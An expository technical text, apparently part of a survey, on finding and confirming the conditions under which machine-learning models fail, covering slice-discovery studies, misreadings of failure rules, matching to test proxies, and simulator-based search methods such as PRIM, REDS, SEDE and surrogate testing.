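Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, checked whether people's conclusions were true. They studied two algorithms that return groups of images instead of rules, so a person has to describe each group in words.

*Domino* (2022) introduced the first algorithm. It uses CLIP, which matches texts to images, to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then clusters the images by these numbers, the tested model's predictions and the correct answers, and reports the clusters where predictions and answers differ most. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second, PlaneSpot. It takes its numbers from the tested model's last hidden layer, compresses them to two dimensions and adds the model's confidence. It ranks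 clusters by error rate times number of errors. For comparison, Johnson and colleagues made groups of randomly chosen errors.

The model under test detected airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each described 12 of the 60 groups of images, so each group was described by three students. For each group, a student saw 20 images with the model's errors marked, wrote one description of where the model does badly, and selected the images that matched the description.

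To test each description, the team then used CLIP to rank images of the same object by their similarity to it. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which algorithm had produced the group or where the model had failed. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on 100 typical images of the object. They excluded 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

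| Source of the group | Correct | Correct, compared with all images of the object | Correct, with contrastive retrieval | Images that fitted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |

Of the 136 descriptions the team could check, 70 (51%) were correct. Only Domino differed significantly from random errors, though PlaneSpot also did at one of the seven accuracy limits the team tried, 30 points. The percentages fit 18 correct descriptions out of 51 for random errors, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 of 44 for Domino. With numbers this small, PlaneSpot could be anything from slightly worse than random errors to much better. Domino's lead is firmer, because it would still be ahead by 53% to 45% even if all its unchecked descriptions were wrong and all the unchecked ones for random errors were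 right.

The share of correct descriptions depends heavily on how the test images are found. CLIP tends to select clear, typical views. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of the images that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli images, so the team compared one CLIP sample with another in its main analysis. Comparing with all images of the object instead lowers the overall share of correct descriptions to 37%. In the contrastive version, CLIP selects images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone. This finds more images that match the description, but also harder ones, and 68% of the descriptions count as correct. Domino ranks first in all three versions, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

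How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of PlaneSpot and Domino groups. The study was large enough to detect a strong relationship but could have missed a weak one.

Readers also disagreed with each other. All three readers wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the PlaneSpot and Domino groups, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. Unclear cases were counted in favour of agreement, because two descriptions were treated as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were, and the annotators disagreed about 22 of the 120 pairs.

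### Why a clear group can mislead

Suppose that 200 of the invented detector's test cases show a person with an umbrella, and that the detector fails on 16 of them. That is 8%, the same as the base rate. An algorithm that uses errors to form its clusters may put 14 of those failures in a group with six of the successes. A reader who sees 14 failures among 20 umbrella images concludes that the detector fails unusually often on umbrellas. The description fits every image in the group, but the conclusion is wrong because the other 180 umbrella images are outside the group, and the detector succeeds on 178 of them.

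Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the algorithms were designed to return groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of probability. The tester measures the failure rate among the images the algorithm picked, but the reader describes those images by a property, and the failure rate among all images with that property can be quite different.

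The reader in the example may still be partly right. Perhaps the 14 failures show umbrellas held so low that they hide the person's head. Comparing them with umbrella images on which the detector succeeds would reveal this, but seeing a page of 20 similar-looking errors doesn't encourage that comparison. One participant in the study asked for a way to retrieve other images to see how good a description was.

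### What an explicit rule settles

The rule "person with umbrella" covers all 200 cases, including the 184 successes. Its failure rate is only 8%, so it never reaches the tester's list. A search program can still isolate the failures by adding conditions, but most such rules fail when checked on a confirmation set. An explicit rule therefore removes the main source of error in Johnson and colleagues' study, as long as the feature values are right.

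Readers may interpret a rule too broadly or too narrowly. Someone who reads "night and rain" may expect trouble at dusk, in fog, or on a road that is still wet after rain, but the 96 failures in 400 cases are not evidence about any of these conditions. Another reader may think only of heavy rain, although most of the 400 cases could be drizzle.

Showing readers some of the cases a rule covers can reveal such differences, as it did for the researcher who asked SemSlicer for texts about gender. The researcher was really interested in power imbalance, and agreed with most of the results after Yang and colleagues reran the program with "power imbalance" as the criterion.

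### Longer rules and higher percentages

People may also believe a rule for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. One rule in each pair was longer, but both covered similar numbers of cases, and in most pairs the two were about equally accurate. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings, so participants could have an opinion but could not check the answer.

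The first experiment collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs. Participants preferred longer rules for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between extra length and preference) and for cities (0.20). For traffic and films, length made no significant difference. The longer rules were no more accurate, so the extra conditions increased people's belief in them without justifying it.

The experiment gives a reason to discount an expert's remark that a four-condition rule "makes sense". An added condition such as "and wipers on" gives the reader a more vivid picture of a rainy night, whether or not it changes the failure rate. The experiment doesn't support using long failure rules, because it measured people's acceptance of rules, not their ability to apply them correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Huysmans and others in which larger models led to slower and less accurate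 answers.

Part of the preference for longer rules comes from misreading "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, not only the people who are in both. A second experiment therefore added test questions in which one of the rules had conditions that could not hold together. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, even though the rules already stated that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously". Among those who passed, the preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The quiz may also have removed careless participants, so the change may not be due only to a better understanding of "and".

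Readers who take the "and" in a failure rule to mean "or" will think the failure region is larger than it is. For example, a driver who reads "night and rain" as "night or rain" will also distrust the detector on dry nights and rainy afternoons.

In a third experiment, participants saw each film rule's number of cases and its percentage of correct predictions. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). Preference rose with the percentage (a correlation of 0.24, compared with zero when the figures were hidden), but the number of cases had no significant effect. Readers who treat failure rules this way will find Rule C, with 58% from twelve cases, more convincing than Rule A. Printing "7 of 12" beside the percentage may not help much, because these participants saw the counts too. It is safer to leave unconfirmed rules out of anything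 written for users.

### Descriptions written by language models

Language models now often write the descriptions, which is another possible source of mismatch. Stringham and colleagues compared four ways of producing them, using failure patterns already known from the test's own categories. A second language model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. Giving a language model all the failed questions and asking what they had in common often scored between 3.5 and 4.5. IntegrAI, which first clusters the questions and then has a language model describe each cluster, never scored above 3.25. The team judged that descriptions rated 3 often left out something essential.

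The team then tested what people learn from such descriptions. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, decided whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read IntegrAI's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

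But the improvement was uneven. People's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the four subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the questions. An average gain can therefore hide harmful misreadings, just as average accuracy can hide a failure region. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading the descriptions, so some of the gain could come from practice.

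An earlier study with the same descriptions found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. That measure can miss understanding, because a person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. Researchers should test whether people understand a description by asking them to predict failures, and should measure the benefit to their work separately.

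### When a feature stands in for the cause

A reader can understand exactly which cases a rule covers and still draw a false conclusion about why they fail. Suppose that rain does not affect the invented detector at all, but unlit roads do, and that the rainy test drives mostly took place on unlit roads. The night cases could then look like this:

| Night cases | Unlit road | Lit road |
|---|---|---|
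| Rain | 90 failures of 300 (30%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Dry | 159 of 530 (30%) | 95 of 1,570 (6%) |

There are again 96 failures in 400 rainy cases and 254 in 2,100 dry ones. If the table has a column for street lighting, a search can find the rule "night and unlit road". Otherwise, rain is the best available substitute, or *proxy*, for an unlit road. The rule "night and rain" then passes every significance test, and it also passes on a confirmation set if the new drives follow the same routes. If engineers respond by collecting rainy images from well-lit streets, those images will not help.

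To test a suspected proxy, a tester changes one condition and holds everything else fixed. With existing data, the tester can approximate this by matching each rainy case to a dry one with the same street lighting and comparing the two groups' failure rates. In the example, 24% of the rainy cases and 24% of their dry matches fail, so the twelve-point gap disappears.

*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) applied matching to 24,424 simulated pedestrians, built from a fixed set of 3D figures. The paper tested a model that marks which pixels belong to a pedestrian, and scored it by intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect overlap. The model did worst on figures 9 and 23. The obvious repair would be to add more training images of both.

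To check this, the program paired pedestrians built from a weak figure with the most similar ones built from a strong figure, based on distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels, the size of the surrounding box and horizontal position. It dropped pairs that were too dissimilar. Before matching, figure 9 scored 0.16 to 0.18 lower than the four best figures. After matching, the gap was between −0.03 and 0.05. For figure 23, the gap was 0.18 to 0.20 before matching and 0.22 to 0.24 after.

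Figure 9 therefore seems to be a proxy for difficult positions in the scene, while something about figure 23 itself gives the model trouble. Three of the strong figures support this reading. Pedestrians built from them averaged only 0.38 to 0.43 when they served as partners for figure 9, but 0.60 to 0.62 when they had no partner. Those without a partner differ from figure 9 in some recorded feature that matters, so they also show where to look next.

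Matching can only hold recorded features fixed, so an unrecorded one, such as a coat that blends into the background, could still explain figure 23. Matching can also remove a real gap. If figure 9 were a small child, matching on size would compare the child only with adults who look equally small, and the gap would vanish even though being small is part of being a child. A tester should match on circumstances, such as street lighting, but not on consequences of the condition, such as a child's size. The study also left out pedestrians the model missed completely, and its scores appear to come from images used in training, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how the model would fail on the road.

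A direct experiment avoids the problem of unrecorded features. Suppose a team stages 100 night scenes and films each one twice, once dry and once under sprinklers, with the same people, clothes, camera and street lights. The detector fails on both versions of 20 scenes, only on the wet version of 14, and only on the dry version of 4. Only the 18 scenes with different results help show whether rain matters. If water made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail wet or dry, and 14 or more of the 18 would fail only when wet about 1.5% of the time. The team can then test the rule's other condition by keeping the sprinklers on and changing only the light.

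Even a clean experiment on a model's inputs only identifies a cause in the input, and the fault that needs repair may be elsewhere. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), on evaluating explanations of language models with counterfactual experiments, describes a model that answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language. Varying the prompt could show which words trigger the Russian answer, but the training data was what needed fixing.

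### A reading test

A tester can find most misreadings in an afternoon with about twenty people like those who will use the rule. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a mistake described above.

1. Write the rule exactly as users will see it, with results from the confirmation set: "On rainy nights, the detector failed in 84 of 410 cases. Overall, it fails in about 8 of 100."
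2. Give the rule to half of the readers, chosen at random. Tell the other half only the overall failure rate.
3. Show everyone the same 24 new cases, without the detector's output. Include eight rainy nights, eight cases that meet just one condition, and eight that meet neither but might tempt a reader, such as fog at dusk.
4. Ask the readers who have the rule which cases it covers. If many of them include a rainy afternoon, they have misread "and".
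5. Ask all readers how many failures they would expect in 100 cases like each one. Compare their answers with measured rates, separately for each kind of case. The rule should raise expectations for rainy nights and leave them unchanged for fog.
6. Ask the readers who have the rule to write down, in their own words, where the detector fails and why. Turn each distinct answer into a labelling guide, collect new cases that match it, and count successes as well as failures. Johnson and colleagues' guide for "people feeding a giraffe", for example, required a person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.
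7. Show the same readers some successes on rainy nights and some failures elsewhere, and ask whether they want to change their answers. Johnson and colleagues suggest such counter-evidence as a remedy for confirmation bias, but did not test it.
8. Reword the rule if necessary, and repeat the test with different readers and different cases.

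## Generating tests with a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can compare wet and dry versions of 100 scenes by changing one number and rendering the scenes again. Filming the same comparison, with sprinklers to wet the scenes, takes a team several nights. The simulator also records every setting, so the tester needs no annotators or tagging model. The resulting rules use the simulator's own settings, such as "sun below the horizon and rain above 4 mm per hour".

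The tester chooses which cases to simulate, which helps cover rare conditions but makes the failure rate among the tests depend partly on those choices. Some failures may also come from the simulator rather than the system under test.

### Testing the edge of a rule

Suppose a search finds the rule "night and rain above 4 mm per hour" for the invented detector. To check the 4 mm limit, the tester renders each of 200 simulated night scenes several times, changing only the amount of rain.

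| Rain (mm per hour) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 200 scenes | 24 | 36 | 68 | 92 | 108 | 116 |
| Failure rate | 12% | 18% | 34% | 46% | 54% | 58% |

The search put the limit at 4 mm because its score favoured a region of that size, not because the failure rate jumps there. At 3 mm, just outside the rule, the detector fails on 34% of the scenes, nearly three times the rate on dry nights. Someone who takes the limit literally would trust the detector too much in moderate rain. The tester should either lower the limit or publish the failure rates for every rain level tested.

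As with the sprinklers, changing only the light then shows whether "night" belongs in the rule.

Tests near the edge of a region are also useful during the search, because a few more results there can move the edge. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes methods that add simulation runs near the edges for this reason.

### Trimming a box with PRIM

Planners and engineers used this kind of search before anyone applied it to learned systems. They call it *scenario discovery*, and use it to find, for example, the conditions under which an electricity grid becomes unstable. *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The analyst runs the simulation with inputs drawn evenly from their whole ranges, marks the runs that produce the outcome of interest, and looks for a box that contains many of them. A box is a rule that gives each input a lower and an upper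 limit, or leaves it unrestricted. The search covers inputs that the user of the system cannot control. For a car, these include rain but not the height of the camera, which is a design choice.

The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box around all the tests and trims it:

1. For every setting, consider cutting off the tests with the lowest values, and separately those with the highest. Each cut removes a fixed share of the tests in the box, say 5%.
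2. Make the cut that leaves the highest failure rate inside the box.
3. Repeat until the box holds too few tests.
4. Compute the failure rate of every box on separate validation tests. Return the best one and all the larger boxes that led to it.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated scenes are failures. The 50 scenes with the least rain contain two failures, and the 50 with the highest sun contain one. Cutting the low-rain scenes would leave 198 failures in 950 scenes (20.8%), and cutting the high-sun scenes would leave 199 (20.9%), so PRIM cuts the high-sun scenes. The gain is tiny, but a mistaken cut this small also does little damage, whereas a decision tree may halve the data with its first split. At the end, a person chooses one of the boxes produced by the successive cuts, weighing precision, recall and the number of settings the box restricts.

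PRIM finds one box at a time, removing the points inside each box before it searches for the next. A tree produces all its regions at once, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that trees often need so many regions to cover the failures that the result can't be interpreted.

### Fewer simulations with REDS

PRIM bases its later cuts on very few tests. After 30 cuts of 5%, about 215 of the 1,000 scenes remain, and the next cut removes 11. With ten settings, PRIM picks the best of 20 possible cuts of about that size, and chance will often determine which one looks best. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, calls the boxes that PRIM finds in small datasets "random to a high extent".

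REDS, short for Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios, adds a step before the trimming:

1. Run a limited number of simulations and train an accurate model, such as a random forest, to predict the outcome from the settings.
2. Draw a large number of new settings evenly from the same ranges.
3. Let the forest label them, without running the simulator.
4. Run PRIM on the labelled points.

Arzamasov explains the benefit by comparing sampling error with the forest's prediction error. If the true failure rate in a strip is *μ* and the strip contains *n* simulated tests, the measured rate has an average squared error of *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*. With *μ* at 30% and 11 tests, that is 0.019, a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The forest can label as many points in the strip as PRIM needs, which nearly eliminates sampling error and leaves mainly the forest's own error. Here, REDS therefore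 tends to make better cuts when the forest's estimate of the strip's failure rate is typically off by less than 14 points.

Arzamasov and Böhm found that REDS needs 50 to 75% fewer simulations on average, depending on the measure of box quality. Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, reran their code and reproduced all the results. But the experiments in the earlier version of the paper used an electricity-grid model and 32 mathematical functions. The reduction could be smaller for a neural network whose output jumps after small changes in the input, because a forest trained on few runs would miss many of those jumps.

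The forest also can't reveal a region that none of the simulations sampled. Its labels are predictions and don't count as evidence, so before reporting a box, the tester has to run the simulator and the system under test on new settings inside it.

To draw the new points, the tester must also know how the inputs are distributed. *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets* (Arzamasov, 2020) notes that this is no problem with simulated data, but with measured data the tester must first estimate the distribution.

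### From real failures to simulator settings

A photograph of a real driver comes without simulator settings, so PRIM cannot be applied to it directly. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, get around this with a method called SEDE, which creates simulated relatives of the real failures. They tested it on three neural networks for monitoring drivers. Two of them sort pictures of heads into nine positions, and the third locates 27 points on the face. The method has five steps:

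1. Take the real images on which the network fails, and compute how much each neuron in an inner layer contributed to the output. Cluster the images by these patterns, which the paper calls heatmaps.
2. For each cluster, run an evolutionary search. It repeatedly mixes and alters simulator settings and keeps those whose images have heatmaps close to the cluster's but whose settings differ from one another.
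3. For each of these images, search for a similar one on which the network fails. Then, for each failing image, search for a similar one on which it succeeds.
4. Give the settings of the failing and passing images to PART, a rule learner.
5. Generate new images that satisfy the failure rules, and retrain the network with them.

The variety in step 2 helps prevent accidental rules. If every simulated face in a cluster had blue eyes and a head turned by 45 degrees, a rule learner could not determine that only the angle matters. Like edge tests, the passing images in step 3 show how little has to change for the network to succeed.

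PART is a covering method that takes each rule from the largest leaf of a partly built decision tree and returns the rules as an ordered list. In one example, the first rule predicts failure if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. The second predicts success if the angle is below 13.34 degrees, and the third predicts failure if the head is turned by more than 30 degrees and tilted by more than 60. The third rule is misleading on its own, because the first rule already covers heads turned by more than 50.34 degrees. SEDE therefore adds the negation of all earlier rules to each failure rule.

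If all the heads in a cluster tilt upwards, the similar passing images tilt upwards too, so PART finds no difference and leaves the tilt out of the rule. SEDE therefore lengthens the rules further by adding the range that the failing images cover for every setting PART has not used. The simulators have 13 and 23 settings, and the search keeps only 25 images per cluster, so some of these ranges are probably accidental. Testing just outside each range would show which ones a tester can drop.

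SEDE produced rules for 26 of the 31 clusters. For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 images that satisfy it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network and simulator | Random simulated images | Inside the rule regions | Real images | Real images after SEDE retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head position, simpler | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.65% | 56.15% |
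| Head position, more detailed | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.03% | 69.68% |
| Points on the face, simpler | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.06% | 86.14% |

In the worst region, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 6.2%. The paper reports a statistically significant drop in 25 of the 26 regions. Some of its p-values are inconsistent with the accuracies. For example, two regions with accuracies of 30% and 31% have p-values of about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 0.0006. But recomputing the p-values from 500 images per group gives significant drops at the 5% level in the same 25 regions.

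All these regions are defined within the simulator. Fahmy and colleagues did not measure how often the networks fail on real images that satisfy the rules. They could have checked the part of the rules that concerns head angles, because the real photographs of heads come with measured angles.

Retraining with images generated from the rules raised accuracy on real images by 18.65, 6.07 and 4.50 percentage points in the three cases. Adding the same number of random simulated images raised it by 4.54 points for the head-position network with the detailed simulator and lowered it in the other two cases. Random images selected for their resemblance to the clusters worked better, but still did not help in those two cases. This suggests that the rules led to more useful training images, even if some of their conditions are accidental.

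The size of the gains is less certain. The team retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on the real test images, so the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. The alternatives had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the reported gains. All the real test images for head position show the same person, so the 18-point gain may not carry over to other drivers.

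The method is slow. The three searches took about 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

### Letting a surrogate choose which tests to run

When one test takes minutes, it pays to skip those whose result is easy to predict. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, do this with *surrogates*, which are quick models that predict the outcome of a test. Every test needs a numerical result that is negative for a failure and zero or more for a success, such as the distance by which a car stops short of a pedestrian, minus the required safety margin. The procedure is as follows:

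1. Run an initial set of random tests. If failures or successes are rare, add tests that lie between known examples of the rarer kind, and run those too.
2. Train seven kinds of surrogate on 80% of the results, measure their average error on the rest, and pick the one with the smallest error *e*.
3. Generate a new test and predict its result.
4. If the prediction plus or minus *e* stays on one side of zero, accept the predicted label. Otherwise run the test and retrain the surrogates.
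5. When the time is up, let the rule learner RIPPER describe the failures.

If the average error *e* is 2, a predicted result of 8 gives a range of 6 to 10, so the program records a success without running the test. A prediction of −1 gives a range of −3 to 1, which includes zero, so the program runs the test. Because *e* is an average, some predictions are off by more than *e*. On the twelve subjects fast enough to check every test, the program mislabelled about 1.4% of the tests.

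Averaged over 16 requirements, the resulting rules had an accuracy of 83%, a precision of 72% and a recall of 88%. Rules learned from random tests had a precision of 57% and a recall of 83%. Jodat and colleagues also tried running tests only near the current boundary between success and failure, in one version within 5% of a tree's limits. The rules learned from these tests had a precision of 62 to 64%, higher than with random testing but lower than with the surrogates.

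These figures apply to systems that fail on somewhat more than a third of random tests, and they would not carry over to a system that rarely fails. If rules for the invented detector had the same recall and false-alarm rate, their precision at a base rate of 8% would be only about 28%.

The 16 requirements apply to five control models from an aerospace benchmark and a program that manages network traffic. The paper does not describe any of them as a learned system, but the procedure needs only settings and results, so it could also be applied to one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests the surrogate idea on Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and on FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path. It combines the surrogate with an evolutionary search for failures and compares this method with running every test in a detailed simulator for the same amount of time.

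In an emergency-braking scenario, the surrogate version found 164 failures on average, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator alone. It also found more with FrenetiX, but fewer (88 against 129) when another car cut in. However, the failure count makes the surrogate version look better than it is. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the emergency-braking failures into clusters, those found with the surrogate belonged to only 11% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. A rule learned from the larger set would describe a small part of the problem very well. Jodat and colleagues also warn against judging a method by its failure count. Slightly changing a failing test usually gives another failing test with the same cause, so they judge a method by the accuracy of its rules.

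### Failures caused by invalid inputs

One of the benchmark models is an autopilot, which has to reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. According to a rule that Jodat and colleagues learned, it fails if, during the first 300 seconds, the pitch wheel is at −28 or lower, which points the nose down, and the throttle is at 0.1 or lower, which leaves the engine almost no power. The aircraft's handbook requires enough throttle and forbids pointing the nose down in a climb. No autopilot could pass these tests, so failing them doesn't show a fault in this one.

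The handbook confirmed 47 of the 56 failure rules for the autopilot as cases of this kind. The other nine could be real faults or more invalid inputs. For the network program, an engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules as descriptions of overload. One of them limits the combined traffic in three priority classes, and the engineer said he could not have worked out that limit from experience.

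A simulator that samples its settings uniformly produces many tests that no camera-based pedestrian detector could pass, such as scenes where the person is completely hidden behind a parked lorry or the fog is too thick for any camera to see them. A search for high failure rates will find these scenes first. Excluding them is reasonable, but a team that decides which scenes are invalid after seeing the failures may be tempted to exclude every embarrassing region. It is safer to set the limits before the search, using the system's operational design domain.

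*Dynasto* (2026), a test generator for automated driving, uses formal rules about how vehicles move over time to decide which failures are valid. It then converts each valid failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups failures with similar sequences. The order of events can matter as much as any single setting, but a rule that only gives a range for each setting cannot express that order.

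Rules about invalid inputs are still worth keeping because pilots make mistakes and sensors send wrong values. Engineers can use the autopilot rule to trigger a warning.

### From searched tests to a failure rate in use

In Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the tests failed when the search used only the detailed simulator, 55% when it also used a surrogate, and 60% with the team's own method. The driving system was the same each time, so the percentages measure how well each search found failures, not how often the system would fail on the road.

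The invented detector shows how large the difference can be. The table groups simulated rainy nights by amount of rain and gives each group's failure rate from the edge test. The last three columns give each group's share of the tests when the tester samples rain amounts evenly, when a search favours heavy rain, and when the tests match real rainy nights.

| Rain (mm per hour) | Failure rate | Even draw | Search | In use |
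|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 18% | 20% | 5% | 72% |
| 2 to 4 | 34% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 4 to 6 | 46% | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 6 to 8 | 54% | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| 8 to 10 | 58% | 20% | 35% | 1% |
| All rainy nights | | 42% | 50% | 24% |

The detector behaves identically in all three columns, but its failure rate is 42% when the tests are drawn evenly, 50% when a search chooses them, and 24% when they match real rain, which is mostly light. The even draw, which is standard in scenario discovery, therefore overstates the failure rate almost as much as the search does.

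To correct the search result, the tester gives each test a weight, which is the share of its group in use divided by the group's share of the tests:

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the failed tests) / (number of tests)

A test in light rain gets a weight of 72/5, or 14.4, and a test in the heaviest rain gets 1/35, or about 0.03. If the search runs 1,000 tests, it finds 9, 34, 92, 162 and 203 failures in the five groups. The weights of these failures add up to 240, so the estimated failure rate is 240/1,000, or 24%.

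The correction makes the estimate less precise. More than half of the 240 comes from the nine failures in light rain. If 14 of the 50 tests in light rain had failed instead of nine, the estimate would be 31%. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%, whereas 1,000 tests drawn in realistic proportions would give an interval of roughly 21% to 27%. If the search had run no tests in light rain, weighting could not have corrected for the gap.

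The weights also assume that the tests within each group are otherwise typical. Tests from a search that steers towards failures are not, because the search makes new tests by altering those that failed or nearly failed. If dark clothing makes failures more likely, the light-rain tests will include far too many people in dark clothing, and the failure rate in those tests will exceed 18%. The tester would have to weight for clothing as well, and for everything else the search over-represents. The tests are also not independent, since many are variations on the same few scenes.

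For this reason, a tester should use the search only to find a rule, then confirm the rule on new settings drawn from inside the region in realistic proportions. Weather records can supply the proportions for rain, but there may be no good figures for clothing or for how people cross the road. Publishing the failure rate for each group beside the total lets someone in a wetter city apply different weights.

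### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Realistic proportions don't help if the simulated rain looks nothing like rain to the detector. Sorokin and colleagues measured how much results depend on the simulator by running 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed one. The simple simulators give the driving system the true positions of other road users and use simplified physics. The two kinds agreed on whether the test failed in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. (The text gives the higher figure for Autoware Mini, but the paper's own precision and recall figures imply that it belongs to FrenetiX.)

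Nearly all of this agreement was on successes. Only 6.5% of the failures in the simple simulator for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% for FrenetiX, also occurred in the detailed one. The simple simulator missed 89% of the detailed simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 75% for FrenetiX. A rule learned from the simple simulator's results would therefore mostly describe failures specific to that simulator.

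SimFusion trains a classifier on the paired runs to predict where the simple and detailed simulators agree, and uses the simple one only when the classifier scores agreement above 0.8. For the same search time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. But among sampled tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed when rerun in the detailed one in the emergency-braking scenario, and 16% with FrenetiX. A rule learner would count these tests as successes, so before trusting a rule, a tester should rerun in the detailed simulator at least the successes near the rule's edge.

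Even a detailed simulator can differ from the real world, and a network may be more or less accurate on simulated images than on real ones. Fahmy and colleagues' first head-position network was right on 87% of random simulated images and 52% of real ones, while their network for points on the face was right on 43% of simulated images and 80% of real ones. A simulator may also lack features that appear in real images. SEDE found no failing images for one cluster, possibly because the real people in it wore jewellery, which the simulator does not offer.

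Comparing overall failure rates is a weak test of a simulator. Suppose a team rebuilds 100 real rainy-night scenes in its simulator, and the detector fails on 24 of the real scenes and 30 of the copies. The rates are similar, but if only 10 scenes fail in both versions, that is hardly more than the seven expected by chance. The detector fails about as often in the simulator as in reality, but for different reasons. The team should therefore compare the results scene by scene, and test any rule from the simulator on a confirmation set of real cases. For a region as bad as Rule A's, the 32 rainy-night cases calculated earlier would be enough.

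## Acting on a confirmed rule

In the confirmation set, the invented detector's failure rate on rainy nights was about 20%. The team can repair the detector, send rainy-night cases to a person, stop using the detector on rainy nights, or publish the weakness. Each action needs evidence that the rule doesn't provide.

| Action | Evidence needed besides the rule | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
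| Change the model's features or design | An experiment that points to the cause | The rule describes a proxy for the cause |
| Collect data and retrain | A learning curve that is still rising | The new data lack what matters, or the model gets worse elsewhere |
| Send matching cases to a person | The reviewers' own error rates | Reviewers overrule correct outputs or stop paying attention |
| Restrict use | A fallback that does better in the region | The fallback does worse |
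| Report the region | A failure rate and interval from fresh data | Readers assume that everything outside the region is safe |

### Repairs at Facebook

Engineers at Facebook have used learned failure rules to repair models. Cito and colleagues present case studies of their tool MMD at the company, and Eberlein and colleagues summarise two of them.

One case concerns Bug2Commit, a model that looks for the commit that introduced a bug. Facebook's programmers add thousands of commits to a shared code base every day, and finding the faulty one quickly lets them undo or fix it. MMD linked the model's errors to long iOS crash traces (lists of the functions that were running when a program crashed), and engineers improved the model by adding features.

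The other concerns a model that recommends on-call staff to handle a problem. The rules pointed to a legacy feature that added noise to the model's rankings, and the engineers suppressed the conditions that caused trouble.

One repair added information and the other removed its influence. The rules alone could not show which repair was right, so people who knew how the features were produced had to work that out. Eberlein and colleagues report no error counts from before and after either repair. A much larger fall in errors on long crash traces than in other errors would support the diagnosis, whereas an equal fall everywhere would suggest that the new features improved the model in general.

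Cito and colleagues also suggest using rules to combine models with different strengths. Suppose a second detector fails on 10% of all cases, compared with 8% for the first, but on only 15% of rainy nights, compared with 24% for the first. Using it for the 400 cases under Rule A would reduce the failures there from 96 to 60 and the overall failure rate from 8% to 7.64%. The team should compare the two detectors on fresh rainy nights, because the search picked Rule A for the first detector's failures in the discovery set, so a comparison on that set would unfairly favor the second.

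### Collecting more data

More cases from a region help only if the model does badly there because it has seen too few examples. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this for the worst group in their hospital audit, patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease. The model's AUROC on this group was 0.81. They kept the other training data fixed, added varying numbers of patients from this group, and retrained the model each time. Plotting the AUROC against the number of added patients gives a *learning curve*.

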